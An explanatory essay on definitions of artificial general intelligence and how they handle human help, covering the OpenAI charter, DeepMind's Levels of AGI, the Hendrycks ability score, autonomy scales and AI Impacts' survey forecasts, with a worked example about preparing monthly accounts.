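# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and how they treat human involvement

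## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Several companies have made it their stated goal, forecasters publish predictions of when it will arrive, and some governments mention it in their strategies, but they do not share a threshold for what counts as AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because the researchers who use it hold very different views about what they are trying to build.

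Definitions of AGI also differ in whether a system must reach the threshold without human help, and they often leave this unstated. A definition may require the system to get from instruction to finished result without human correction, or it may allow people to set the task, correct its mistakes and check the output. A program that drafts a contract for a lawyer to fix is less capable than one that produces a contract ready to sign, but a loosely worded definition covers both.

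### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). It described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could "replace human brains" in the work. In his account, people still give the orders that the systems carry out. He feared a fully automated war machine that its owners could send into action "without delay or resistance".

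The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he emailed friends for a better title and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper only years later. Goertzel had doubts about the term because no real system is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is. But it suited researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Independence was part of the idea early on, as shown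 by a definition from Goertzel that requires "autonomous self-control", quoted in jasmi.news' history of the definitions, *agi (disambiguation)*.

### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It has since appeared in contracts. Almost every word in it reflects a choice on which other definitions differ.

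"Economically valuable work", read literally, includes physical work such as laying bricks and lifting patients, but many later definitions leave this out. Mitchell attributes the change to robots' continued difficulty in handling objects, which led AGI to mean cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes AGI in its overview *AGI* as automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to any economic criterion, because it reduces scientific and social questions to money. An economic criterion also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own parents.

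A definition that requires a system to do "most" work must specify how work is counted. A system that can do 60% of the tasks in every occupation can do most tasks but no whole occupation. Counting hours or wages would give different answers. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, that the charter leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

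A definition that requires a system to outperform humans has to specify which humans. Definitions in use variously choose the typical worker in each job, a trained expert or the best person alive. "Outperform" excludes systems that only match humans, but it doesn't set a standard for reliability or cost. A system might write better reports than an analyst nine times in ten and invent the figures the tenth time, or it might do flawless work at ten times the analyst's salary. If a definition doesn't state the reliability and cost it requires, each reader has to decide whether such a system outperforms the analyst.

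The plural "systems" could mean one program that does everything or a collection of specialist programs, such as one for law and another for accounts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish a system that people can train for any task from one that can already perform many tasks, and they list other senses of "general". The distinction matters for human involvement because someone has to retrain the first kind of system for new tasks.

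The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" bears most directly on human help, but it is easily left out. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They say this definition is similar to the charter's framing and stresses task performance over the autonomous pursuit of goals. It drops the autonomy requirement and counts systems that only match human performance. OpenAI's own wording also varies. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

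### Reliability and two kinds of autonomy

The word "highly" in OpenAI's charter implies that autonomy is a matter of degree, but the charter sets no threshold for how autonomous a system must be. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, wrote in 2019 of AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and that the EU used the same words in its AI Act of 2024.

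The word also has two meanings that come apart in practice. Autonomy as an ability is how far a system can carry a task without human involvement. Autonomy as a permission is how far the people in charge let it act without asking them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the two mismatches: a system with broad permissions that performs poorly on long tasks, and a highly capable one that works under close supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), drawing on work by Feng and colleagues, makes a related point about testing. Developers can design a system's autonomy independently of its capability, so a high score on a standard test does not show how often the system will turn to its user. Evaluators would have to measure the involvement it requests. (Researchers at Google DeepMind have drawn up separate graded scales for performance and autonomy.)

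The charter makes better sense if "autonomous" refers to a system's ability to work without supervision rather than its permission to do so. If it referred to permission, a regulator could prevent AGI from ever existing by requiring a person to sign off on every output, even if the people signing never found anything to change. However, ability is harder to observe than permission, because an onlooker cannot easily tell whether a supervised system needed its supervisor.

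Reliability is the share of attempts that end in an acceptable result under stated conditions, including any human help. A claim that a system is 90% reliable means little if the reader doesn't know whether someone was correcting the system.

### Five places where people can enter

People can enter a piece of work at five places:

- choosing and specifying the task;
- building the harness, the software around an AI model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions;
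- correcting the system while it works;
- checking the finished result;
- bearing responsibility, which means answering for the damage if the result is wrong.

Preparing a company's monthly accounts involves all of them. GMA CPA, an accounting firm, describes the job as making the internal records agree with the bank statements, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers. Small errors can compound from month to month.

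Suppose an AI system prepares a company's accounts. The finance manager tells it which subsidiaries to include, which accounting rules apply and when she needs the figures. An engineer connects it to the bank feed and the ledger, and adds a rule that rejects any entry whose two sides do not balance. An accountant checks the work partway through, sees that the system has booked a customer's advance payment as income, and has it redo the entry. A colleague compares the finished accounts with the bank statements, and the finance director signs the accounts.

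A made-up example shows how much depends on which of these people the definition admits. Suppose the job has 20 steps, and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. A single uncorrected error makes that month's accounts wrong. The accountant who looks in catches and fixes 90% of the errors. The colleague at the end catches 90% of the sets of accounts that are still wrong and sends them back for repair. The company requires correct accounts in 95 months out of 100.

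| Help that the definition allows | What the system delivers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None, not even a request | Nothing; it waits for an instruction | Fails |
| A specified task | Nothing usable; it cannot reach the bank feed or the ledger | Fails |
| A specified task and a harness | 36 clean months in 100 | Fails |
| The same, with correction during the work | 90 clean months in 100 | Fails |
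| The same, with a final check and repair | 99 clean months in 100 | Passes |
| All of this, but no person may answer for the result | 99 clean months in 100 and nobody to sign | Fails |

Every row describes the same system. If engineers cut its error rate per step from 5% to 0.25%, it would barely pass with only a task and a harness, with 95 months in 100 free of errors. So a forecaster whose definition allows correction and repair can say that the milestone is already here, while one whose definition forbids them has to wait until errors are about 20 times rarer. The whole delay comes from the clause about help, though how many years it would last is a separate question.

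The arithmetic also gives a reason to distrust definitions that allow unlimited help. With the same accountant and the same final check, a system that gets one step in three wrong would just meet the standard. The accountant would be correcting about six of the 20 steps every month, and it would be odd to credit the system with the accounts. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) calls such products "Human-Instead-of-AI" and proposes identifying them by measuring the share of tasks that a system completes without mandatory human intervention. In the paper's results, such products scored 0.38, against 0.85 for systems built to its own rules. But the measure is ambiguous in the same way as the word "autonomy". If "mandatory" covers company policy as well as need, a manager who insists on approving everything lowers the score of a system that needs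 no approval.

A check that only grades the finished accounts is part of the test, but it becomes help if flawed accounts go back for repair before the result is counted. Human bookkeepers also have help from software, a supervisor and perhaps an auditor, so a definition that forbids help only to the machine compares an unaided machine with an aided person.

In tests on accounting work, AI models have made enough errors that whether they count as able to do it depends on whether a definition allows human help. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports on a trial of 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, including the month-end close, in which the best accuracy was 77.3%. DualEntry, which ran the trial, concluded that the models are strong drafting tools but that their errors can cascade without validation. The company sells accounting software, so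 it has an interest in that conclusion. In summer 2025, the research team Penrose Labs had models close the books of a real software company using a year of its data. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* concluded from the results that popular models were not suited to accurate accounting. Those models are now more than a year old, so that conclusion should not be applied to current ones.

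The RAND study itself used all five kinds of help. Language models wrote most of its prose. The lead researcher supplied outlines and conceptual direction, and people moved the drafts between models by hand, which a harness could do. Reviewers then corrected the drafts over dozens of rounds, finding wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. Each co-author checked every reference at the end, and the human authors took responsibility for any remaining errors. One can therefore defend either answer to whether AI could write a policy report in late 2025, depending on whether this help is allowed.

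Few people would want a definition that forbids all five. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives people the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing" and also expects them to bring responsibility to the work. For "highly autonomous" to be consistent with this, it has to leave the choice of task and the responsibility with people. The open dispute is mainly about correction and checking. The harness is a borderline case, because an elaborate one can contain a lot of human knowledge about how to do the job.

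### Capability, deployment and social change

A date for AGI also depends on which event the forecaster is dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events, the first of which is when a system first has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. The third is societal transformation, which begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

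The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months and a sufficiently capable system might help speed up its own deployment.

Their example of a false disagreement is a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because they are predicting different events. In accounting, for example, the researcher is predicting when a system will first be able to close a company's books, and the economist is predicting when firms will employ noticeably fewer bookkeepers.

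The order of the stages holds only if the same rule about human help applies to all of them. Firms could deploy a system that needs correction, and employ half as many bookkeepers to correct it, years before any system can close the books unaided. If the term AGI is reserved for unaided systems, the labour market would then change before AGI exists. Conversely, a system that needs no help may exist while the law still requires an accountant's signature, and to an outsider its deployment would look like that of a weaker system.

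Forecasts can differ for reasons other than definitions. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. To check whether this is true of two forecasters, one has to get both to use the same stage, threshold and permitted help, and then ask each for a date again.

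## Two scales that score ability apart from autonomy

Two papers propose measuring AGI by scoring what a system can do, without counting its autonomy. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places systems on a grid. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up test results into a percentage. A system could reach AGI on either scale while people still direct its work, and neither paper specifies how much those people may do while the system takes the test.

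### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine earlier definitions, including Turing's imitation game and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. Five can be stated briefly. A definition of AGI should describe capabilities rather than the processes behind them, so a system does not have to be conscious or think as people do. It should measure both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. It should leave out physical tasks but include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask a person for help. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if that makes them harder to grade. And the definition should mark stages along the way instead of a single endpoint.

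The sixth principle is to measure potential rather than deployment, so a system qualifies once it has demonstrated that it can do the tasks at the required level, even if nobody puts it to work. The principle excludes deployment because deployment depends on law, ethics and public acceptance as well as on technology. Those non-technical factors would affect whether a system met a definition that required it to have replaced a given share of workers, but not one that required only the ability to replace them.

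The grid has two columns for generality and six rows for performance. The examples date from 2023 and 2024.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
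| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The fifth version of *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* renamed level 4 "Exceptional".

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is people fluent in English. A Competent AGI must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most". They expect a very high percentage, though below 100%, since people are considered generally intelligent even though each person fails at some tasks. They also propose no benchmark, so the grid defines levels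 of ability but provides no test for deciding which level a system has reached.

### Mechanical Turk at level 0

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a marketplace where software can send small jobs to people and collect their answers. A program can use it like a very general machine, to label photographs, transcribe speech or judge whether a review is sarcastic. The grid puts it at level 0, under "human-in-the-loop computing", the same level as pocket calculator software.

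The Mechanical Turk entry implies that ability contributed by people does not count as the machine's, a rule about human help that the rest of the grid lacks. The rule is easy to apply to Mechanical Turk, where people do all of the work, but a service in which a model handles 80% of the jobs and passes the hard 20% to people has no obvious place on the grid. The most natural reading, though Morris and colleagues don't state it, is to rate only what the model does alone and then ask whether that amounts to most tasks.

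"Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people can. The paper adds that in practice DALL-E 2 may be only Competent, one level lower, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work, and skilled prompt writers sell theirs online. By this estimate, skilled prompting raises DALL-E 2's performance by a full level, which the paper's grid credits to the model.

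Asking for help also makes a system's ability harder to score. Suppose a system preparing a company's accounts stops at an ambiguous payment and asks the finance manager what it was for. Morris and colleagues would count this in the system's favour, because they consider knowing when to ask one of the abilities that generality requires. But a test designer would still have to decide whether the finished accounts, which depend on the manager's answer, count as the system's work.

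### Why ability unlocks autonomy without requiring it

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and a system divide the work. For each level of autonomy, they predict the level of ability at which that division is likely to succeed.

| Autonomy | Division of work | General AI likely to make it work |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None |
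| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | None; Competent narrow AI is enough |
| 2: Consultant | The AI takes a substantial role when a person calls on it | Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads; the person gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

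Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose the level for each task. The paper gives the example that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will want to drive to teach a learner, to take a licence exam, for pleasure, or when bad weather obstructs the sensors. The car is just as able when a person drives it, and an AGI rated Competent keeps that rating when it works under constant supervision.

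The ladder also gives a rough idea of how much requiring autonomy raises the threshold for AGI. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for many existing definitions, but they match OpenAI's charter, which specifies "highly autonomous systems", to Virtuoso AGI, the level at which they also expect full autonomy to become workable. A forecaster who adds that requirement therefore has to wait for systems to reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults instead of the 50th. However, the pairing of autonomy rungs with ability levels is a prediction from 2023, not based on measurements of how much supervision systems at each level need.

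### Ten abilities and one percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They specify these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Psychologists used statistical analysis to group tests on which the same people tend to do well, and they used these groups to identify broad abilities and the narrower ones within them. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

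The definition scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each and adds the scores. A total of 100% means AGI. Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory retrieval, for example, has 6 points for fluency in producing ideas and words, and 4 for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 received 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
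|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models on the definition's website, so 57% is not an estimate of AI's ability in late 2026. In October 2025 they judged a score of 100% unlikely within a year, but the published scores don't cover models recent enough to check that. Anyone may grade a newer model, since the definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, but two graders could give it different scores.

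Hendrycks and colleagues' scale gives no points for autonomy itself. They have separate names for systems that can do particular things without people. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely and acquire resources, and "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. Either might arrive before or after AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reviews definitions of AGI and grades them on how clearly they settle such matters. It notes that readers can infer from the structure of the tests that autonomy is excluded, but that the definition never states whether performance in response to prompts is enough. It is enough in an ordinary intelligence test, where an examiner asks every question, but at work someone also has to notice that there is a question.

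### A score of 90% with no long-term memory

A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage would score 90% in total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case because the total would not show that the system has a form of "amnesia".

Suppose the system prepares monthly accounts, and each month the finance manager adds one standing instruction, such as how to book a customer's advance payment. A human bookkeeper would need 12 instructions over the year. The system remembers nothing from earlier months, so the manager has to give it one instruction in January, two in February, and so on up to 12 in December, for a total of 78. Even if the accounts are perfect, the system needs 66 reminders that a bookkeeper would not.

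Reminders from a person cannot count toward an AI's score on the definition's own tests. One memory item requires an AI to apply a user's preferences and corrections "unprompted over time", and another has it format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. If a person restates the preference or the standard, the item no longer tests the AI's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of software that compensates for gaps in memory. They describe feeding a model a huge record of past work at every session as a "capability contortion", which is expensive and breaks down once a task has accumulated days or weeks of material. They would prefer a memory module that keeps adjusting the model itself as it gains experience.

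A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is more lenient about added software. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They accept any method of remembering, as long as it works. They admit that this is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator, and that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. As a minimum safeguard, they would give the human comparison group the same tools.

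Burnell and colleagues could give a system credit for an automatic notebook, but a finance manager with a notebook is not a built-in tool. The case is harder if the manager pastes in a file of the system's own notes each month. A short script could do that, so she is only standing in for a missing part of the harness. If she instead works out which of last year's instructions apply to this month's payments, she is doing the remembering. Replacing her with the script would show which role she plays. If the accounts stay correct, the whole system deserves some points for memory. The memory score should stay at zero if the accounts go wrong, because the reminders were her contribution.

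How much depends on the answer is a matter of how one combines the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average, on the ground that general intelligence means adequate ability throughout, and recomputes the scores with an adjustable exponent p. The usual formula of this kind raises each ability's score, as a fraction of full marks, to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

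AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Smaller values of p lower the scores of uneven profiles more. The amnesiac system scores 90% at p = 1 and 81% at p = 0.5, and its score falls to zero as p approaches zero. For GPT-5's published profile, the corresponding scores are 57%, 49% and zero. Counting the manager's reminders as memory therefore raises the amnesiac system's score from 90% to 100% under the ordinary average, and from zero to 100% in the limit as p approaches zero.

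### Putting autonomy inside the threshold

Other proposals combine ability and autonomy. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as having high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so a highly intelligent and versatile system that cannot act by itself does not qualify. This definition helps identify systems that could escape human control, since a person has a chance to stop a system that depends on them at each step.

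Chojecki (2025) tries to quantify autonomy in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The scale, named after Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can harness, runs from AAI-0 (fixed scripts) to AAI-4 (full AGI). It scores systems on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning and memory, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean, so a score near zero on any axis lowers the whole index.

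To score autonomy, an evaluator counts the actions the system takes on each task without interruption, divides each count by a cap, limits each result to 1, and averages them. If the cap is 100 actions and the system takes 40, 80 and 250 on three tasks, the raw score is (0.4 + 0.8 + 1) / 3, or about 0.73. The evaluator then rescales this score between a baseline and a target. AAI-0 requires 0.95 on scripted work, while AAI-1 requires 0.5 on bounded tasks. The lower level has the higher threshold because scripted work needs little supervision; a payroll script can run for years without human intervention. An autonomy score therefore means little without the difficulty of the tasks.

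The count also doesn't record why a person stepped in. A system that stops to ask about a doubtful invoice loses autonomy points it would have kept by guessing, although Morris and colleagues regard stopping to ask as a sign of ability. A bad guess would lose points only on other axes.

Chojecki's measure of self-revision handles human help more carefully. When a system modifies itself, the evaluator records how much of the work the system did at each of three stages: proposing the change, making it and validating it. If the system proposes and makes a change but people run all the acceptance checks, it scores 0.67 when the stages are weighted equally. One could score the accounts the same way, with separate marks for preparing, correcting and checking them, and readers could then apply their own rule about human help.

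Some scales go further and require the system to develop without people. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the AAI levels, requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement for its AGI level. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reserves its top level for systems that can evolve without any human intervention once they have a goal, however vague. A system could close a company's books alone for ten years and still fall short of these levels because engineers had to build its successor. Reaching them is a much later milestone than working unaided, and closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues call Recursive AI.

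### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. This definition gives the best reason for keeping autonomy out of a measure of ability, because it makes autonomy a design choice. The paper lists five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

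To show that the roles don't depend on ability, the paper considers one agent, with one model and one set of tools, that gets the same request in each role. The user wants help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the two divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis, hand over the reading, and take control if the agent starts inventing references. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research over a long stretch and asks for preferences and expert advice. The user can comment and request changes but can no longer take over. In the remaining roles, the user only approves or watches.

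An evaluator who looked only at the finished reports might not be able to tell which arrangement produced which, while one who counted uninterrupted actions would give the same agent very different scores depending on the arrangement. A fairly weak agent can also run by itself on simple, well-defined tasks, which counts against reading the Google DeepMind ladder as a strict sequence in which full autonomy is possible only at Virtuoso AGI or above.

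The scale's "user" may also be another AI system. An agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy on this scale, but if that user is an AI system, no person is involved. A definition therefore cannot use these levels in place of a clause about human help unless it also states who the user is.

Companies that deploy agents also have reasons to separate ability from autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a framework for a large enterprise in which an agent's capability level informs but does not determine how much autonomy the company allows it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also give autonomy its own scale, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. But they define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control, which a test might measure, whereas Feng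 and colleagues define it by the designer's intention. To measure this capacity, evaluators would have to remove the supervision that the designer built in and see whether the agent still did the work.

### Objections to the grid and to the tests

*Defining AI Agents* recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for treating generality as binary and propose five levels of it instead. The criticism is fair, because a system that could run an entire accounts department but nothing else would be too broad for the grid's narrow column and too limited for its general one. The two-way split also allows human help to change a system's classification. Ten narrow programs and a person who picks the right one for each job might together cover a wide range of tasks, and an evaluator who overlooked the person would place the programs in the general column.

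A defender of the grid could answer that its performance rule already contains a finer measure, the share of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. Publishing that share would provide much of the information that extra columns would, but someone would still have to decide where on the finer scale AGI begins.

The objection to the percentage score is that its tests were made for people. A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards, for example, probably does well on other memory tasks. The same may not be true of a machine, which may have practised on the test or may solve it in a different way. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that many psychological tests may not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person, and that researchers should check this before using them.

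Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They ask graders to reword questions and try similar ones, so that memorised answers do not pass, and they treat good results on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient. The theory behind the tests also makes it somewhat harder for them to change the standard later because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, they took the list of abilities from a source they cannot revise. They still chose how to adapt the tests, which conditions to set for memory and how to add up the results.

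*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to a list of 16 in the psychological literature, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. They acknowledge that equal weights are one option among many. The results can be strange, since planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as simple reaction time. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage to 20% and shrinking the others in proportion would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 51%.

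Burnell and colleagues argue that existing efforts, including this one, cover too little of human cognition and lack a robust comparison with people. Their own list has ten faculties, among them attention, metacognition and social cognition. They would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks as the AI system, under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This replaces the idea of a well-educated adult with actual results. But half of the sample would do badly at preparing company accounts, so beating the sample's median is far easier than beating the median of skilled adults, which the grid requires.

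Even a perfect profile would leave largely open whether a system needs human correction. Many of the items in the Hendrycks tests, such as naming the larger of two numbers or drawing circles with a mouse, take seconds or minutes, too little time for anyone to step in as they could during a month of bookkeeping. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that they measure the abilities of a mind and do not claim to predict automation. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that researchers have not yet established how each faculty relates to performance in real work, and that anyone deploying a system must test it on the whole job.

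## Expert surveys about unaided machines

Neither of these scales predicts a date. Many of the dates that journalists and policy analysts quote come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the largest series of these surveys and has asked researchers about machines that work "unaided" four times since 2016.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the October 2023 survey round, which drew 2,778 researchers. One group was asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group was asked when unaided machines would be able to do every job, and its combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions appear to treat human help the same way, so the 69-year gap must have another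 cause.

### Who answered

Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 15% replied. A pilot had shown that a $50 reward raised the response rate, so they offered it to everyone. In the invitation, they described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about it.

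This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach this level. However, most respondents were therefore estimating the date of an event they had not thought about at length. People working in industry were also 61% as common among respondents as among a sample of non-respondents, so the results lean towards academic opinion.

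In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), no participant answered every question. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, and others estimated when "full automation of labor" (FAOL) would. After removing unusable answers, Grace and colleagues had 1,714 responses for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

### What "unaided" covers

The survey defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do each one better than people and at lower cost. Both questions included instructions to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any part of the work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror.

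Neither definition explains what "unaided" means. Human workers take instructions from employers and customers, so the term most naturally allows a person to set the task. It seems to rule out machines that need a person to correct or check their work. The exception for jurors removes some cases in which a person has to bear responsibility. But respondents still have to guess whether a machine that asks one clarifying question halfway through a job counts as unaided.

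Grace and colleagues were more exact in seven narrower tasks that they added in 2023. In one, a machine receives specifications and must build a website that takes payments, "without more input from humans". In another, it receives a one-sentence research question and must run a machine-learning study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept. A person may specify these tasks but may not help with them afterwards. HLMI and FAOL would be easier to interpret if their definitions also ruled out further human input.

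### From three numbers to one curve

Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until each was reached. The other half received three time spans and estimated the probability for each. Counted from the date of the survey, the spans were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier round, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

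They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, which starts at zero and can have a long tail into the future. The fitted curve F_i(t) is the probability that respondent i would give to the milestone having arrived by year t. The combined forecast is the plain average of the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

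The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. People often mistakenly describe it as the date given by the median researcher. If four researchers in ten are certain that machines will do every job by 2100 and the other six are certain that they won't, the average probability is 40%, even though each researcher's own estimate is either 0% or 100%.

The FAOL answers come close to this pattern. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The HLMI answers are less divided. Some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, and this lowers the average probability for every relevant year.

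A gamma curve can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points, so some of the individual fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. The choice between averaging the individual curves and taking their median matters more, and he is unsure which is right.

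### The dates

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the 2023 survey, the HLMI and FAOL dates are ten years apart at 10% probability and 69 years apart at 50%, partly because the FAOL curve is so flat. In Adamczewski's recalculation with the original method, the FAOL average reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (six years earlier than the published figure) and 80% in 2843. Between 2051 and 2110 it rises by about half a percentage point a year. If five respondents in a hundred changed their probability of FAOL by 2110 from 0% to 100%, the 50% date would therefore move about ten years earlier. The HLMI average rises from 20% to 50% between 2031 and 2047,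 so the same change would move its 50% date by less than three years.

The flat curve is also a reason not to read much into the FAOL date moving 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 date is based on 202 answers. Over the same period, the dates for the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year.

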